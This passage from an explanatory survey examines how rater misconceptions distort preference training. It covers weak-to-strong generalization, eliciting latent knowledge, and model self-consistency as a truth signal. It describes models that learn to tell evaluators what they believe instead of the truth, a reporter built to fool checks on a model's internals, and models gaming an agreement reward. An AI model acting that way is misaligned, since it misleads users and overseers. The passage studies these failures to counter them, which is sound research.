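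Suppose a rater scores several programs and never notices that one has a vulnerability. The scores then contain no information about how the rater feels about vulnerabilities, and a developer could infer a reward that encourages them. Now suppose the rater also scores a program whose vulnerability they do notice. If, to use illustrative numbers, they give 2 to a program they think is valid and free of vulnerabilities, and −1 to one they think is valid but vulnerable, a vulnerability must lower the score by 3. A developer who knows that the program scored 2 is also vulnerable can correct its score to −1. The rater's mistake does no harm here because the rater recognises the same fault elsewhere and the developer knows which programs have it. More generally, the ambiguity about the reward disappears if the true features of every possible output are combinations of features that raters believe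 they see in some observation. Raters must therefore at least sometimes perceive every kind of fault that can occur.

Raters who lack access to evidence are only partly comparable to raters who lack the competence to judge it, because the two problems need different remedies. A developer can fix a lack of access by showing the rater the missing evidence, such as a log, but a rater who cannot follow a proof gains nothing from looking at it longer.

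The other seems to me more serious for factual correctness, because the corrections recover the rater's values, and comparisons on easy questions would already show that people prefer true answers to false ones. The developer still doesn't know which answers are false. Both papers assume that the learned reward can read the whole record, including the parts the rater missed. This is reasonable for a hidden installation failure, because the evidence is on the machine. For a disputed claim about maritime law, the full record would have to include whether the claim is true, and the developer may have no such record. Lang and Forré themselves say it may be unrealistic to assume that a learned reward could read everything in very complex environments.

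### Correcting for what the rater believes

Belief-based corrections require knowing the rater's beliefs in advance, and the NumPy example shows the effect of getting them wrong. If the rater's real trust is t and the developer assumes u, the inferred value of NumPy is 5 × t/u. Assuming 85% when the truth is 90% gives 5.3, which does little harm. Assuming 90% when the truth is 10% gives about 0.6, and the agent then learns to use the verbose log, as it would under standard RLHF. Assuming 10% when the truth is 90% gives 45, and the agent would attempt the installation even with almost no chance of success. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that, if there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. The bound is looser when the observations come close to leaving an ambiguity.

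Lang and Forré relax the requirement of exact knowledge. The developer needs only a model of the rater that *covers* the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of true returns and feedback that the true one can. If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, it leads to the correct returns. But a covering model can be too permissive. In one example, a rater watches a hand press a button on a small grid and doesn't care which way round the scene is. A model that includes this indifference leaves no ambiguity, but one that allows any reward for pressing the button leaves some. So the developer still has to know something about the rater's values.

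For practice, Lang and Forré propose using a capable language model's internal activity as the list of features:

- One version of the model reads what the rater saw and stands in for the rater's beliefs.
- A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the internal activity, learns to predict the rater's scores from this version.
- The developer then applies the same probe to a version of the model that reads the full record.

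The same model can fill both roles if the rater lacks only access to the evidence, with the hidden material removed when the model stands in for the rater. If the rater lacks competence, the stand-in must also share the rater's blind spots. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable stage of its training. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal, and they did not test it. If the stand-in noticed an error that the rater missed, the probe would learn that raters like that error. The theory gives no guarantee for a stand-in that is only approximately right.

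Raters also have beliefs about what a model can do, which *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) separates from beliefs about what it did. In the paper's example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road, but a car that learns this preference and drives imperfectly may go over the edge. In a comparable factual case, a rater might prefer answers with exact figures because they assume the model gets figures right. A weaker model would then learn to give exact figures that are wrong.

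The remedy here is to brief the raters rather than reinterpret their choices. In a study with people, Dandekar and colleagues found that priming raters with different ideas of an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. The ideal belief is one that leads to the best policy training can reach with the given comparisons, though the researchers concede that finding it may require perfect knowledge. They also prove that if a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each later step relative to the one before. The loss is at most 10δ when γ is 0.9 and 100δ when γ is 0.99. The proof assumes that raters choose without noise and that training respects every choice, so the bound is more a guide to what matters than a forecast.

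### Correcting for how reliable the rater is

A simpler approach leaves the rater's beliefs alone and estimates how far to trust each judgement. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every comparison a weight w between 0 and 1, the probability that the reported choice matches the true preference. If m is the model's agreement with the reported choice, running from −1 to 1, the predicted probability of that choice is

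1/2 + (w − 1/2) · m

At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At w = 1/2 the comparison has no effect, and below 1/2 it counts in the opposite direction, so a developer could use a rater whose competence is known to be 40%.

We can't get that knowledge from the choices alone. If we replace every w with 1 − w and reverse every preference in the model, so that m becomes −m, the formula gives the same probabilities. As in the earlier example of two worlds with identical votes, mostly reliable raters with one set of preferences produce the same data as mostly unreliable raters with the opposite set.

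Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reaches a similar limit using a model of attention. In this model, the log-odds of a choice equal the rater's default tendency plus the true gap in value multiplied by the attention the rater gives it. Suppose raters choose one answer 57% of the time, which means log-odds of about 0.3. If they have no default tendency, the answers may be nearly equal, with a gap of 0.3 and full attention, or far apart, with a gap of 3 and attention of only 0.1. Raters may also see no difference in substance and lean towards a familiar format. Xing proves that value, attention and default tendencies can't, in general, be separated using choices alone. More judgements help if raters' defaults are known to be neutral, but the number needed to find out which answer is better grows with the inverse square of attention, so a tenth of the attention requires a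 hundred times as many judgements.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is the best answer, B the second best and C the worst. Raters prefer A to B 52% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 80% of the time, because C's fault is obvious only next to B. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total wins. B wins 128 of every 200 comparisons and A wins 107, so B gets the highest score although most raters preferred A to both other answers. In a related finding, Xing showed that votes from Chatbot Arena contain more circular preferences, which scores cannot reproduce, than chance explains. Measurements other than choices, such as response times, may help to identify attention. In a separate dataset of perceptual comparisons, response times carried information about the size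 of the gap that the choices did not. They may not do so for factual claims, since a rater can be quick and confident about a misconception.

When several people judge the same comparison, their disagreements are another source of evidence. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates both the hidden true preference and each annotator's reliability, alternating between the two to refine them. The method assumes that a true preference exists, but not that it is an objectively correct answer. It can identify careless annotators because they disagree with everybody. But if four raters share a misconception about a drug and the fifth is a pharmacist, the method would tend to treat the pharmacist as unreliable for disagreeing with the other four.

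## A strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

A language model may know more than the person or model that judges it. For example, it may have learned pharmacology in pre-training from textbooks its rater has never read. Preference training might then bring out what the model already knows, even if some of the rater's verdicts are wrong, or it might teach the model to say whatever the rater believes.

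Researchers studying this question often use labels such as "this answer is correct" instead of comparisons, and they call the judge who supplies the labels a weak supervisor. A comparison is a label on a pair of responses, so most of the arguments also apply to preference training.

### Two reporters with the same training score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) poses the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system protects a diamond by operating machinery that the owner can't follow, and the owner watches the room through a camera. The system plans its actions using a model that predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture would still look fine. But a model that predicts these pictures accurately must represent the tampering somewhere, because the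 tampering produces them. Christiano and colleagues use the term "latent knowledge" for such facts, which shape the model's predictions but are not visible in them.

The owner could add a component that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", which the researchers call the reporter. The owner can't label the hard cases, so they train the reporter on easy ones, in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. At least two kinds of reporter would fit these labels perfectly:

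- The *direct translator* converts the prediction model's own picture of the room into human terms. If the model tracks what is at each point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's position and answers "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack".
- The *human simulator* uses only what the owner would see, and works out what the owner would conclude from it.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree on every easy case and differ when the tampering is good enough to fool the owner. Their training scores are identical, so the labels give no reason to prefer the direct translator. If the owner made a single mistake in the labels, the human simulator would score higher, because it would reproduce the mistake and the direct translator would not.

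Researchers have tried adding training rules that favor honest reporters over human simulators. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers change when the prediction model's internal state changes, because a human simulator depends on less of that state. But a reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that the owner would consider possible. Its answers would vary as required but still give the owner no information about the diamond.

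Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails. Their arguments therefore show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would.

### When agreeing with the supervisor pays better

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned these arguments into theorems. They define a truthful answer as one that is true and an honest answer as one that the model considers most likely to be true. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and is honest but not truthful when repeating one of their mistakes. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable model with enough information is truthful exactly when it is honest. Honesty therefore leads to factual correctness only on matters the model is in a position to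 know.

In their main example, a developer trains a model to say whether a program is correct. A human engineer judges each program, and the model earns 1 if its answer matches the engineer's and 0 otherwise. The model can become an *evaluator simulator*, which is the same as the human simulator except that the judge doesn't have to be human.

A model is *robustly capable* over a set of situations if it gives the answers with the highest expected reward in each of them. The evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* if, for at least one question, the model's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. According to Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model is the evaluator simulator.

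The result follows because the reward depends only on whether the model matches the engineer. Suppose the engineer approves 90% of programs that contain a certain timing bug, and the model can recognise the bug. Calling such a program correct then gets an average reward of 0.9, and calling it incorrect gets 0.1, so the model maximises its reward by giving the false answer. If the engineer instead made random mistakes on 10% of all programs, the true answer would get an average reward of 0.9, and the model would maximise its reward by answering truthfully.

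With yes-or-no labels, training rewards truthful answers whenever the engineer is right more than half the time on each kind of program that the model can tell apart. The engineer's average accuracy matters much less. An engineer who judges 95% of programs correctly can still teach the model to answer falsely about the other 5% if the model can recognise them. That model gives the same answers as an honest one wherever the engineer is reliable.

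### Perfect labels on easy cases

A developer might try to avoid this by training only on programs so simple that the engineer never makes a mistake, and then using the model on harder ones. But under Theorem 5.2, training may still produce the evaluator simulator instead of an honest agent if the evaluator never errs in training but does err in some other situation, and the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents.

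A strategy is *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either of them. For example, training a model until it passes a capability test is indifferent between an honest model and an evaluator simulator, because both would pass. It is not indifferent between a capable model and an incapable one, which would fail.

The proof compares a model that says what is true with a model that says what the engineer believes. Both give the same answers on simple programs, so the second model also does perfectly in training. But when a program has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to see, the second model calls the program correct. This resembles the earlier problem of two worlds with identical votes, except that here the data fit two models equally well instead of two states of the world.

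The paper's title overstates Theorem 5.2, which shows only that training *may* go wrong, not how likely that is. "No guarantee" would be a fairer summary than "impossibility". The result is still bad news for a developer who can't check the hard programs, because the model's answers to the simple ones can't show which kind of model they have.

### Where the proofs leave room

Both theorems concern training that depends only on the model's outputs. An honest model and an evaluator simulator may give the same answers, but the honest model works out whether the program runs correctly, while the simulator predicts what the engineer will think. A method that could detect this difference inside the model could reward the honest route, and the premise of indifference would then fail. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback from interpretability, the study of models' internal workings.

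The proofs don't show that such a method exists. The reporter that uses the internal state as random numbers suggests that a crude test of a model's internals can be fooled too. The probe that Wen and colleagues tried also failed, which is another reason for caution.

Training may also favour the honest policy without any inspection. If a model already represents whether code works but is poor at predicting what engineers overlook, the honest policy may be easier to learn. The developer would need evidence of this before relying on it.

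That escape works better against Theorem 5.2 than against Theorem 5.1. When the engineer makes learnable mistakes, an honest model earns less reward than a simulator, so training can produce an honest model only if it stops short of the optimum. Training does stop short in practice, and this may even help. Awano and Suzuki (2026) note in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that in earlier experiments with weak supervisors, training had to stop early to keep the student from fitting the supervisor's labels too closely.

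### Students that outdo their supervisors

Those earlier experiments come from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Working at OpenAI, they used a small model as a stand-in for a human supervisor and a large one as a stand-in for a model that knows more than people do. They first trained the small model on true labels and had it label new examples. Then they trained the large model, the student, on the small model's labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on true labels, which gives a ceiling. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

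gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. The recovered fraction is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and negative if it does worse.

The tasks included 22 language datasets, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions, and a set of chess puzzles. On the language tasks, a GPT-4 model that learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap. The supervisor's errors depended on the question, so they were not random. The researchers explain the gain by saying that the labels only have to indicate which part of the student's existing knowledge the developer wants, without teaching it anything new.

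Changing the training target raised the recovery to nearly 80%. The new target mixes the supervisor's label with the student's answer, which is first rounded to yes or no. For instance, if the supervisor gives a claim a 30% chance of being true, the student's answer rounds to yes (100%), and the two have equal weight, the target is 65%. This lets the student depart from the supervisor's label when it is confident.

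The results were much worse on the task closest to preference training, in which a GPT-2-level supervisor labelled comparisons for a GPT-3.5-level reward model. Burns and colleagues describe the generalization as particularly poor, and every method they tried fell far short of recovering the full gap. They concluded that simple RLHF would probably scale poorly to models that surpass people.

They also identified two reasons why their experiments may be easier than the real problem. The student's pre-training text already contained human-level answers to these kinds of questions, which may have made the knowledge unusually easy to bring out. A future model will probably also have a detailed representation of how people think, so it could imitate human errors, whereas the student may have had no ready way to imitate the errors of a small model.

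The second reason seems especially important for factual claims. Popular misconceptions appear many times in the human writing used to train a strong model, so a human rater's mistakes based on them should be easier for it to predict than the errors of a model like GPT-2. Experiments with small models as supervisors therefore probably overstate how much human error a student would discard.

### A simulator can beat its supervisor too

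A student's gain over its supervisor doesn't establish that the student has learned the truth, because an evaluator simulator can show the same gain. Suppose one of the earlier raters who were right 60% of the time overall but usually wrong on a fifth of the questions, where a popular error misled them, labels claims as true or false. Suppose also that the student knows the truth about all the claims, so the ceiling is 100%.

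If the student can recognise the misleading questions, its best guess about the rater's label is the popular error on those and the truth on the rest. A perfect simulator would therefore score 80%. It would beat its supervisor by 20 points and recover half of the gap while repeating every popular error. If the student can't recognise the misleading questions, the rater appears to be right 60% of the time on every question. The student's best guess about every label is then the truth, so it scores 100%.

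The theorems are consistent with the success of weak supervision, because a student can discard the supervisor's errors that it can't predict and still learn the ones it can. The share of the performance gap recovered doesn't show which errors remain, so a developer would have to look separately at the questions the supervisor usually gets wrong.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) gives a related account of real training. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so the student learns the truth if it is a simpler pattern than the supervisor's scattered mistakes. But some mistakes are simple too. If a rater tends to approve of whatever agrees with the user, then agreeing with the user is an easy rule that fits many labels, and the student is likely to learn it.

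*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyzes a mathematical version of this filtering for students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels they receive, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a language model. In the simplest case, such a student's squared error is the error it would make even with true labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent. It filters out the rest of the supervisor's error. A more accurate supervisor therefore does not always produce a more accurate student. In one example, the supervisors in two settings have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one setting and 6 in the other.

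### Unfamiliar questions

Burns and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of question, but real supervisors also have to judge material outside their experience. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) give the example of a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. To imitate this situation, they trained the supervisor on one kind of data and had it label another.

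In the first test, the supervisor learned to classify ordinary photographs and then labelled photographs with 19 kinds of distortion. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19. The table below shows some of the tasks the researchers tried next. The scores are accuracies, except in the last two rows, which show the share of responses that GPT-4o judged better in a comparison.

| Data that the supervisor labels | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
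|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, familiar | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% | 61% |
| Satellite images from an unfamiliar period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% | below 0 |
| American medical exam questions, after training on Indian ones | 25.7% | 27.6% | 36.4% | 18% |
| Comparisons about harmlessness, familiar | 59.8% | 61.5% | 67.0% | 23% |
| Comparisons about harmlessness, after training on helpfulness | 59.8% | 61.4% | 67.0% | 22% |

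With unfamiliar material, the student's gain disappeared on images but hardly changed on comparisons. This may be partly because the unfamiliar comparisons came with three times as many training examples. Even on familiar comparisons, the student recovered less than a quarter of the gap. Of these tasks, the medical questions are the closest to factual claims. The student for those questions, a model adapted to medicine called Meditron-70B, learned little from a supervisor that answered correctly about a quarter of the time.

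Jeon and colleagues propose using several supervisors and having the student learn how much weight to give each. Training starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree, then alternates between updating the student and updating the supervisors' weights. The student usually gave the best supervisor the largest weight without information about which was best. With three supervisors, recovery on harmlessness comparisons after training on helpfulness rose from 22% to 59%, but recovery on the medical questions rose only from 17.5% to 19%.

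The supervisors in the main experiments differed only in their random starting points, and the researchers acknowledge that such supervisors may not capture the diversity of human annotators. The method also starts from examples the supervisors agree on, so if human raters all held the same misconception, it would treat that misconception as an easy example and build on it.

### Reward models on other people's preferences

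Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, returned to the task on which Burns and colleagues had done worst. They collected three datasets of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Within each group, the datasets differed in their prompts, their styles of response and how annotators judged the responses. Each supervisor, a model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, learned from half of one dataset and labelled the other half. Its student, a model from the same family with 8 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then tested both models on the same dataset and on the other two in the group, without further training.

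Gains on the training dataset often failed to carry over to other datasets. One student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was 1.48 points more accurate than its supervisor on that data, but only 0.52 points more accurate on the RAIL dataset. Another student, trained with the confidence method on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, recovered 1,537.5% of the gap there but did 0.39 points worse than its supervisor on Anthropic's data.

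A recovery of more than 1,500% is due more to how recovery is measured than to how well the student performs. When the ceiling is barely above the supervisor, even a small gain becomes a very large percentage. For example, a gain of 1.23 points would produce this figure if the gap between supervisor and ceiling were 0.08 points. Le and colleagues therefore also report the difference between student and supervisor in points, which is easier to interpret.

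They suspected that training on weak labels overwrites general knowledge from pre-training with habits specific to one dataset. Their remedy is a penalty that grows as the student's internal activity moves away from that of a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty raised the gain of students trained on the UltraFeedback dataset from 0.60 to 4.41 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. It still failed in some cases, including one where a student scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset.

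This supports the idea that much of the useful knowledge was in the student before training. But the test labels are also preferences. A reward model that learned to favor confident answers could transfer well between datasets if the annotators of both prefer such answers, so good transfer is not evidence of factual correctness.

### Deciding when to listen to the supervisor

If some of the supervisor's labels do harm, the student could be trained without them on questions it can already answer. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a classifier to estimate the probability that the student can answer a question correctly. They trained it on questions with known answers, each marked by whether the student got it right. If the estimated probability for a new question is above 80%, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the supervisor's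 label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

The classifier's scores look sensible. It gave the student a 99.6% chance of knowing whether "cancer" was the right answer to a question about cells that no longer control their cycle. The chance was 13.4% for "acid snow" as the answer to a question about what forms when certain gases dissolve in rain.

The student was a model with 14 billion parameters, and the supervisor was GPT-2. The three benchmarks cover science, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and everyday reasoning:

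| Benchmark | Supervisor | Student, all weak labels | Student, selective labels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (passages) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 89.7% |

Selective labels helped on every benchmark. On BoolQ, though, the student recovered only 15% of the gap, while the confidence method of Burns and colleagues did worse than the supervisor. The selective method also learns from true answers on another dataset, so the two methods don't differ only in how they use the same weak labels. Lang, Huang and Li report that the classifier carries over to other subjects and harder questions, which matters because a developer would want to use it where no answer key exists.

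Harris and colleagues told the student what its supervisor was like instead of choosing between labels. They gave a model simple sums with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The model earned 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting it, where s represented how suggestible the evaluator was and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 during training. If s is spread evenly over that range, it averages 1, so a model that doesn't know s earns as much on average by accepting wrong answers as by rejecting them. A model that is told s can learn to accept wrong answers when s is above 1 and reject them when it is below 1.

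After training, the researchers gave the model a description it had never seen, that its evaluator was not suggestible at all. Its average accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for a model that had received no descriptions. But the model learned to use the description in only six of the nine training runs, and in the other three it kept agreeing with wrong answers. The method also requires the developer to know how unreliable the supervisor is on each example, which is easy to arrange in an experiment but hard when the errors come from a rater's misconceptions.

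### What the supervisor and the student each have to bring

Weak labels can teach a strong model the truth only if pre-training has already brought it close. Awano and Suzuki prove a result of this kind for small two-layer networks that learn a reward. In their model, pre-training has narrowed the relevant feature down to a limited set of possible directions, and the network uses the weak supervisor's labels to find the right one. The number of examples needed grows roughly as s^1.5, where s is the number of dimensions in that set, and does not depend on the much larger number of dimensions in the input.

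However, their proof assumes that the supervisor's errors are small, roughly below 1/√s, and those errors limit how precise the student can be. The supervisor is weak in the sense that it is small and specialised, and it is nearly right about its own task. The result explains how a student can learn efficiently from such a supervisor, but it doesn't apply to one with a serious misconception.

The supervisor's labels also have to be right more often than wrong on each kind of question that the student can recognise. This should hold when a hurried rater makes occasional mistakes, and a capable student may well end up more accurate than the rater. But when most raters share a misconception, their labels are mostly wrong on the questions it affects, and training on their comparisons rewards a capable student for keeping the misconception.

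A more capable student doesn't necessarily do better. It knows more facts, which makes them easier to draw out, but it is also better at recognising the questions its supervisor gets wrong, so it may learn to reproduce those errors.

A developer can't establish from the weak labels alone that these conditions hold. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the supervisors give the same answers but the truth differs, so any student trained on those answers is the same in both. The student's squared error is higher than its supervisor's in one world (4.25 against 3.25) and lower in the other (8.25 against 11.25). The developer can't determine which world they are in, however much unlabelled data they have.

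For the linear students that Li and Cai study, the number of checked labels needed to choose well among several supervisors depends on how many supervisors there are and how their students differ, not on the size of the student's internal representation. A fairly small checked sample might therefore be enough to decide which supervisors to learn from. For an ordinary language model, a developer would also have to include questions on which the supervisors share a misconception, because a student's overall gain can hide its errors on those questions.

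## A model's own confidence as a signal of truth

A developer whose raters know less than the model could take the labels from the model itself. The idea is that a model should answer a question the same way every time if it knows the answer, and in different ways if it is guessing. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, used this consistency to build preference pairs without human judgement, partly because human fact-checking is slow and expensive. They cite Min and colleagues, who reported that professional fact-checkers needed about nine minutes to check one machine-written biography.

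### From a biography to a preference pair

Suppose the prompt asks for a short biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model writes several responses (ten for each person in the experiments).
2. GPT-3.5 splits each response into claims that contain one fact each, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
3. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "In what year was Yo-Yo Ma born?" The question has to be specific. If it were "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", a model might answer "the cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, and it would seem unsure about the instrument when only the question was vague.
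4. Llama-1 7B, a small model from Meta, answers each question 20 times. A program groups the answers that contain the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the". The claim's truth score is the share of answers in the largest group, so 15 matching answers give a score of 0.75.
5. A response's score is the average over its claims. In every pair of responses to the same prompt, the one with the higher score becomes the winner. The researchers discard ties.

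Ten responses per person make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set gave up to 13,320 pairs for DPO. The trained model then answers without resampling.

A second variant replaces steps 3 and 4 with FactScore, a checking method from Min and colleagues. A model tuned for fact-checking compares each claim with the relevant Wikipedia article, and the response's score is the share of its claims that the article supports.

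The confidence score is the share of answers in the largest group, whether or not that group agrees with the claim in the response. Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1955. If 16 of the 20 answers gave 1955, the false claim "born in 1951" would score 0.8, and so would the true claim in a competing response. The score measures how consistently the model answers a question, not whether the response gave the most common answer. Training on it favours responses that stick to questions the model answers consistently, but does little to make the model answer those questions correctly.

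### Results for biographies and medical questions

The tests used 59 people and 50 medical conditions that had not appeared in training. The table shows the average number of right and wrong claims per response and, in brackets, the share that were right. The starting models had only learned to imitate example answers.

| Model and task | Starting model | Confidence pairs | Wikipedia pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
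| Llama-1, biographies | 13.8 right, 12.2 wrong (57%) | 10.6 right, 2.9 wrong (78%) | 14.8 right, 3.8 wrong (81%) |
| Llama-2, biographies | 12.2 right, 5.2 wrong (70%) | 11.3 right, 2.1 wrong (85%) | 17.1 right, 2.0 wrong (90%) |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.8 right, 6.3 wrong (63%) | 12.3 right, 6.9 wrong (64%) | 10.9 right, 4.5 wrong (71%) |
| Llama-2, medical | 11.8 right, 6.8 wrong (64%) | 11.4 right, 4.8 wrong (70%) | 12.5 right, 3.5 wrong (78%) |

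The paper's best-known result is that the Wikipedia variant of its method cut the error rate by 58% on biographies and 40% on medical questions, compared with Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences. Compared with the same model, the confidence variant cut it by 39% and 19%.

FactScore also graded the results, which gave the Wikipedia variant an advantage because the same kind of check had produced its training labels. But human evaluators, who also used Wikipedia, confirmed its improvement on Llama-1, from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. They did not evaluate the confidence variant.

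The sampled answers always came from Llama-1, even when the model being trained was Llama-2. The Llama-2 results therefore show what a model can learn from an older model's confidence, which is closer to weak supervision than to learning from itself.

### When a misconception gets the higher score

The confidence labels favor true claims over false ones only if the model repeats true claims more often than false ones within the domain. A popular misconception can break this condition, because a model that has read it many times will repeat it consistently.

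For example, two responses to a prompt about the Vikings might make the same four claims, each with a score of 0.9, and each add a fifth. Response A correctly adds that Vikings reached North America in about the year 1000, and 12 of the 20 sampled answers give that date. Response B falsely adds that Viking warriors wore horned helmets, but 16 of the 20 answers mention horns.

| Response | Fifth claim | Score of fifth claim | Average score |
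|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | 12/20 = 0.6 | (4 × 0.9 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.84 |
| B | false | 16/20 = 0.8 | (4 × 0.9 + 0.8) / 5 = 0.88 |

B wins, and DPO makes the model more likely to write about horned helmets. Drawing more samples makes this error more likely. If the model gives these answers 60% and 80% of the time in the long run, the false claim gets the higher score about nine times in ten with 20 samples, and almost always with 200.

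Changing the scoring rule wouldn't help either. Tian and colleagues' rule would give a response that denied the horns the same 0.8 as one that asserted them. Scoring by the share of answers that agree with the claim as written would give the denial at most 0.2.

### How often agreement goes with truth

AUROC measures how well agreement would label preference pairs. It is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer gets the higher agreement score, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 50% is no better than chance.

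Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions. Each model answered every question once, then three more times. Agreement among the answers ranked a right answer above a wrong one 77% of the time for DeepSeek and 79% for Sonnet. The confidence the models stated with their first answer did much better, at 96% and 94%. All three extra answers repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. These figures are rough because the models made so few errors.

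Errors that a model repeats every time are the main problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each question and separated the errors that every answer repeated from those that varied. They scored answers by how much the samples varied in meaning, which is close to the method of Tian and colleagues. Across four models and two sets of questions, this score ranked right answers above wrong ones 82–92% of the time for errors that varied, but only 36–54% for repeated errors. Larger models made far fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated ones or slightly more. So as models grow, resampling can expose a smaller share of their errors.

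In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 sampled answers and found a similar problem. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was this consistent in 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was similar, at 48% for GPT-4.1 and 52% for GPT-4.1-mini.

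These figures imply that the answers with less agreement were right about 35% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 32% for mini. Assume that a pair's errors are independent. Agreement would then pick the right answer about 67% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 79% for mini, in pairs where one answer has high agreement, the other has low agreement, and exactly one is right. Agreement is informative for both models, but less so for GPT-4.1, which is more consistent.

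A second model could help detect errors if it has different misconceptions. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated one. They improved detection by also using a second model's internal activity. Ding's results are less encouraging, because some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than expected by chance.

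### Confidence in unfamiliar domains

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models how confident they were in their answers. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on difficult tasks and often underconfident on easy ones. When predicting a person's age at death to within a year, they were 34% confident on average, but their predictions had only a 10% chance of being right. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports a related pattern across programming languages and compares it to the finding that the least competent people tend to overestimate themselves the most.

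If a model's confidence were too high by the same amount on every claim, the same response would still win each pair, so the preference labels wouldn't change. The labels become less accurate when the error varies, for example when one response discusses a scientist's childhood, the other discusses her physics, and the model is overconfident only about physics. They also become less accurate when confidence within a domain is unrelated to truth.

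*Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality* (2025) also objects that agreement depends on the model's ability to produce an answer and may not reflect what it knows. It proposes asking the model to judge an answer it is shown, but that signal has its own problems.

Agreement also becomes less trustworthy when training rewards it directly. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) had models invent tasks and judge eight times whether they could do each one, then rewarded them according to the share of judgements in the majority. On a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms rose from 56% to 63% for a Llama model and from 62% to 68% for a Qwen model. But the models learned to invent tasks on which agreement was easy, including tasks that mentioned generating images, and the researchers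 had to filter these out. Tian and colleagues' pipeline is less exposed to this problem because a fixed model supplies the samples. If a developer kept resampling the model during training, the model could raise its score by becoming more repetitive.

### Factuality and instruction following together

A model that makes fewer false claims may also become less helpful. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied this in *FLAME* with Llama-2 70B, using one set of preference pairs for instruction following and another for factuality. The model itself scored the instruction-following pairs, while a separate procedure checked claims against retrieved documents for the factuality pairs. The factuality labels therefore don't depend on the model's confidence, but the two goals would conflict even if they did.

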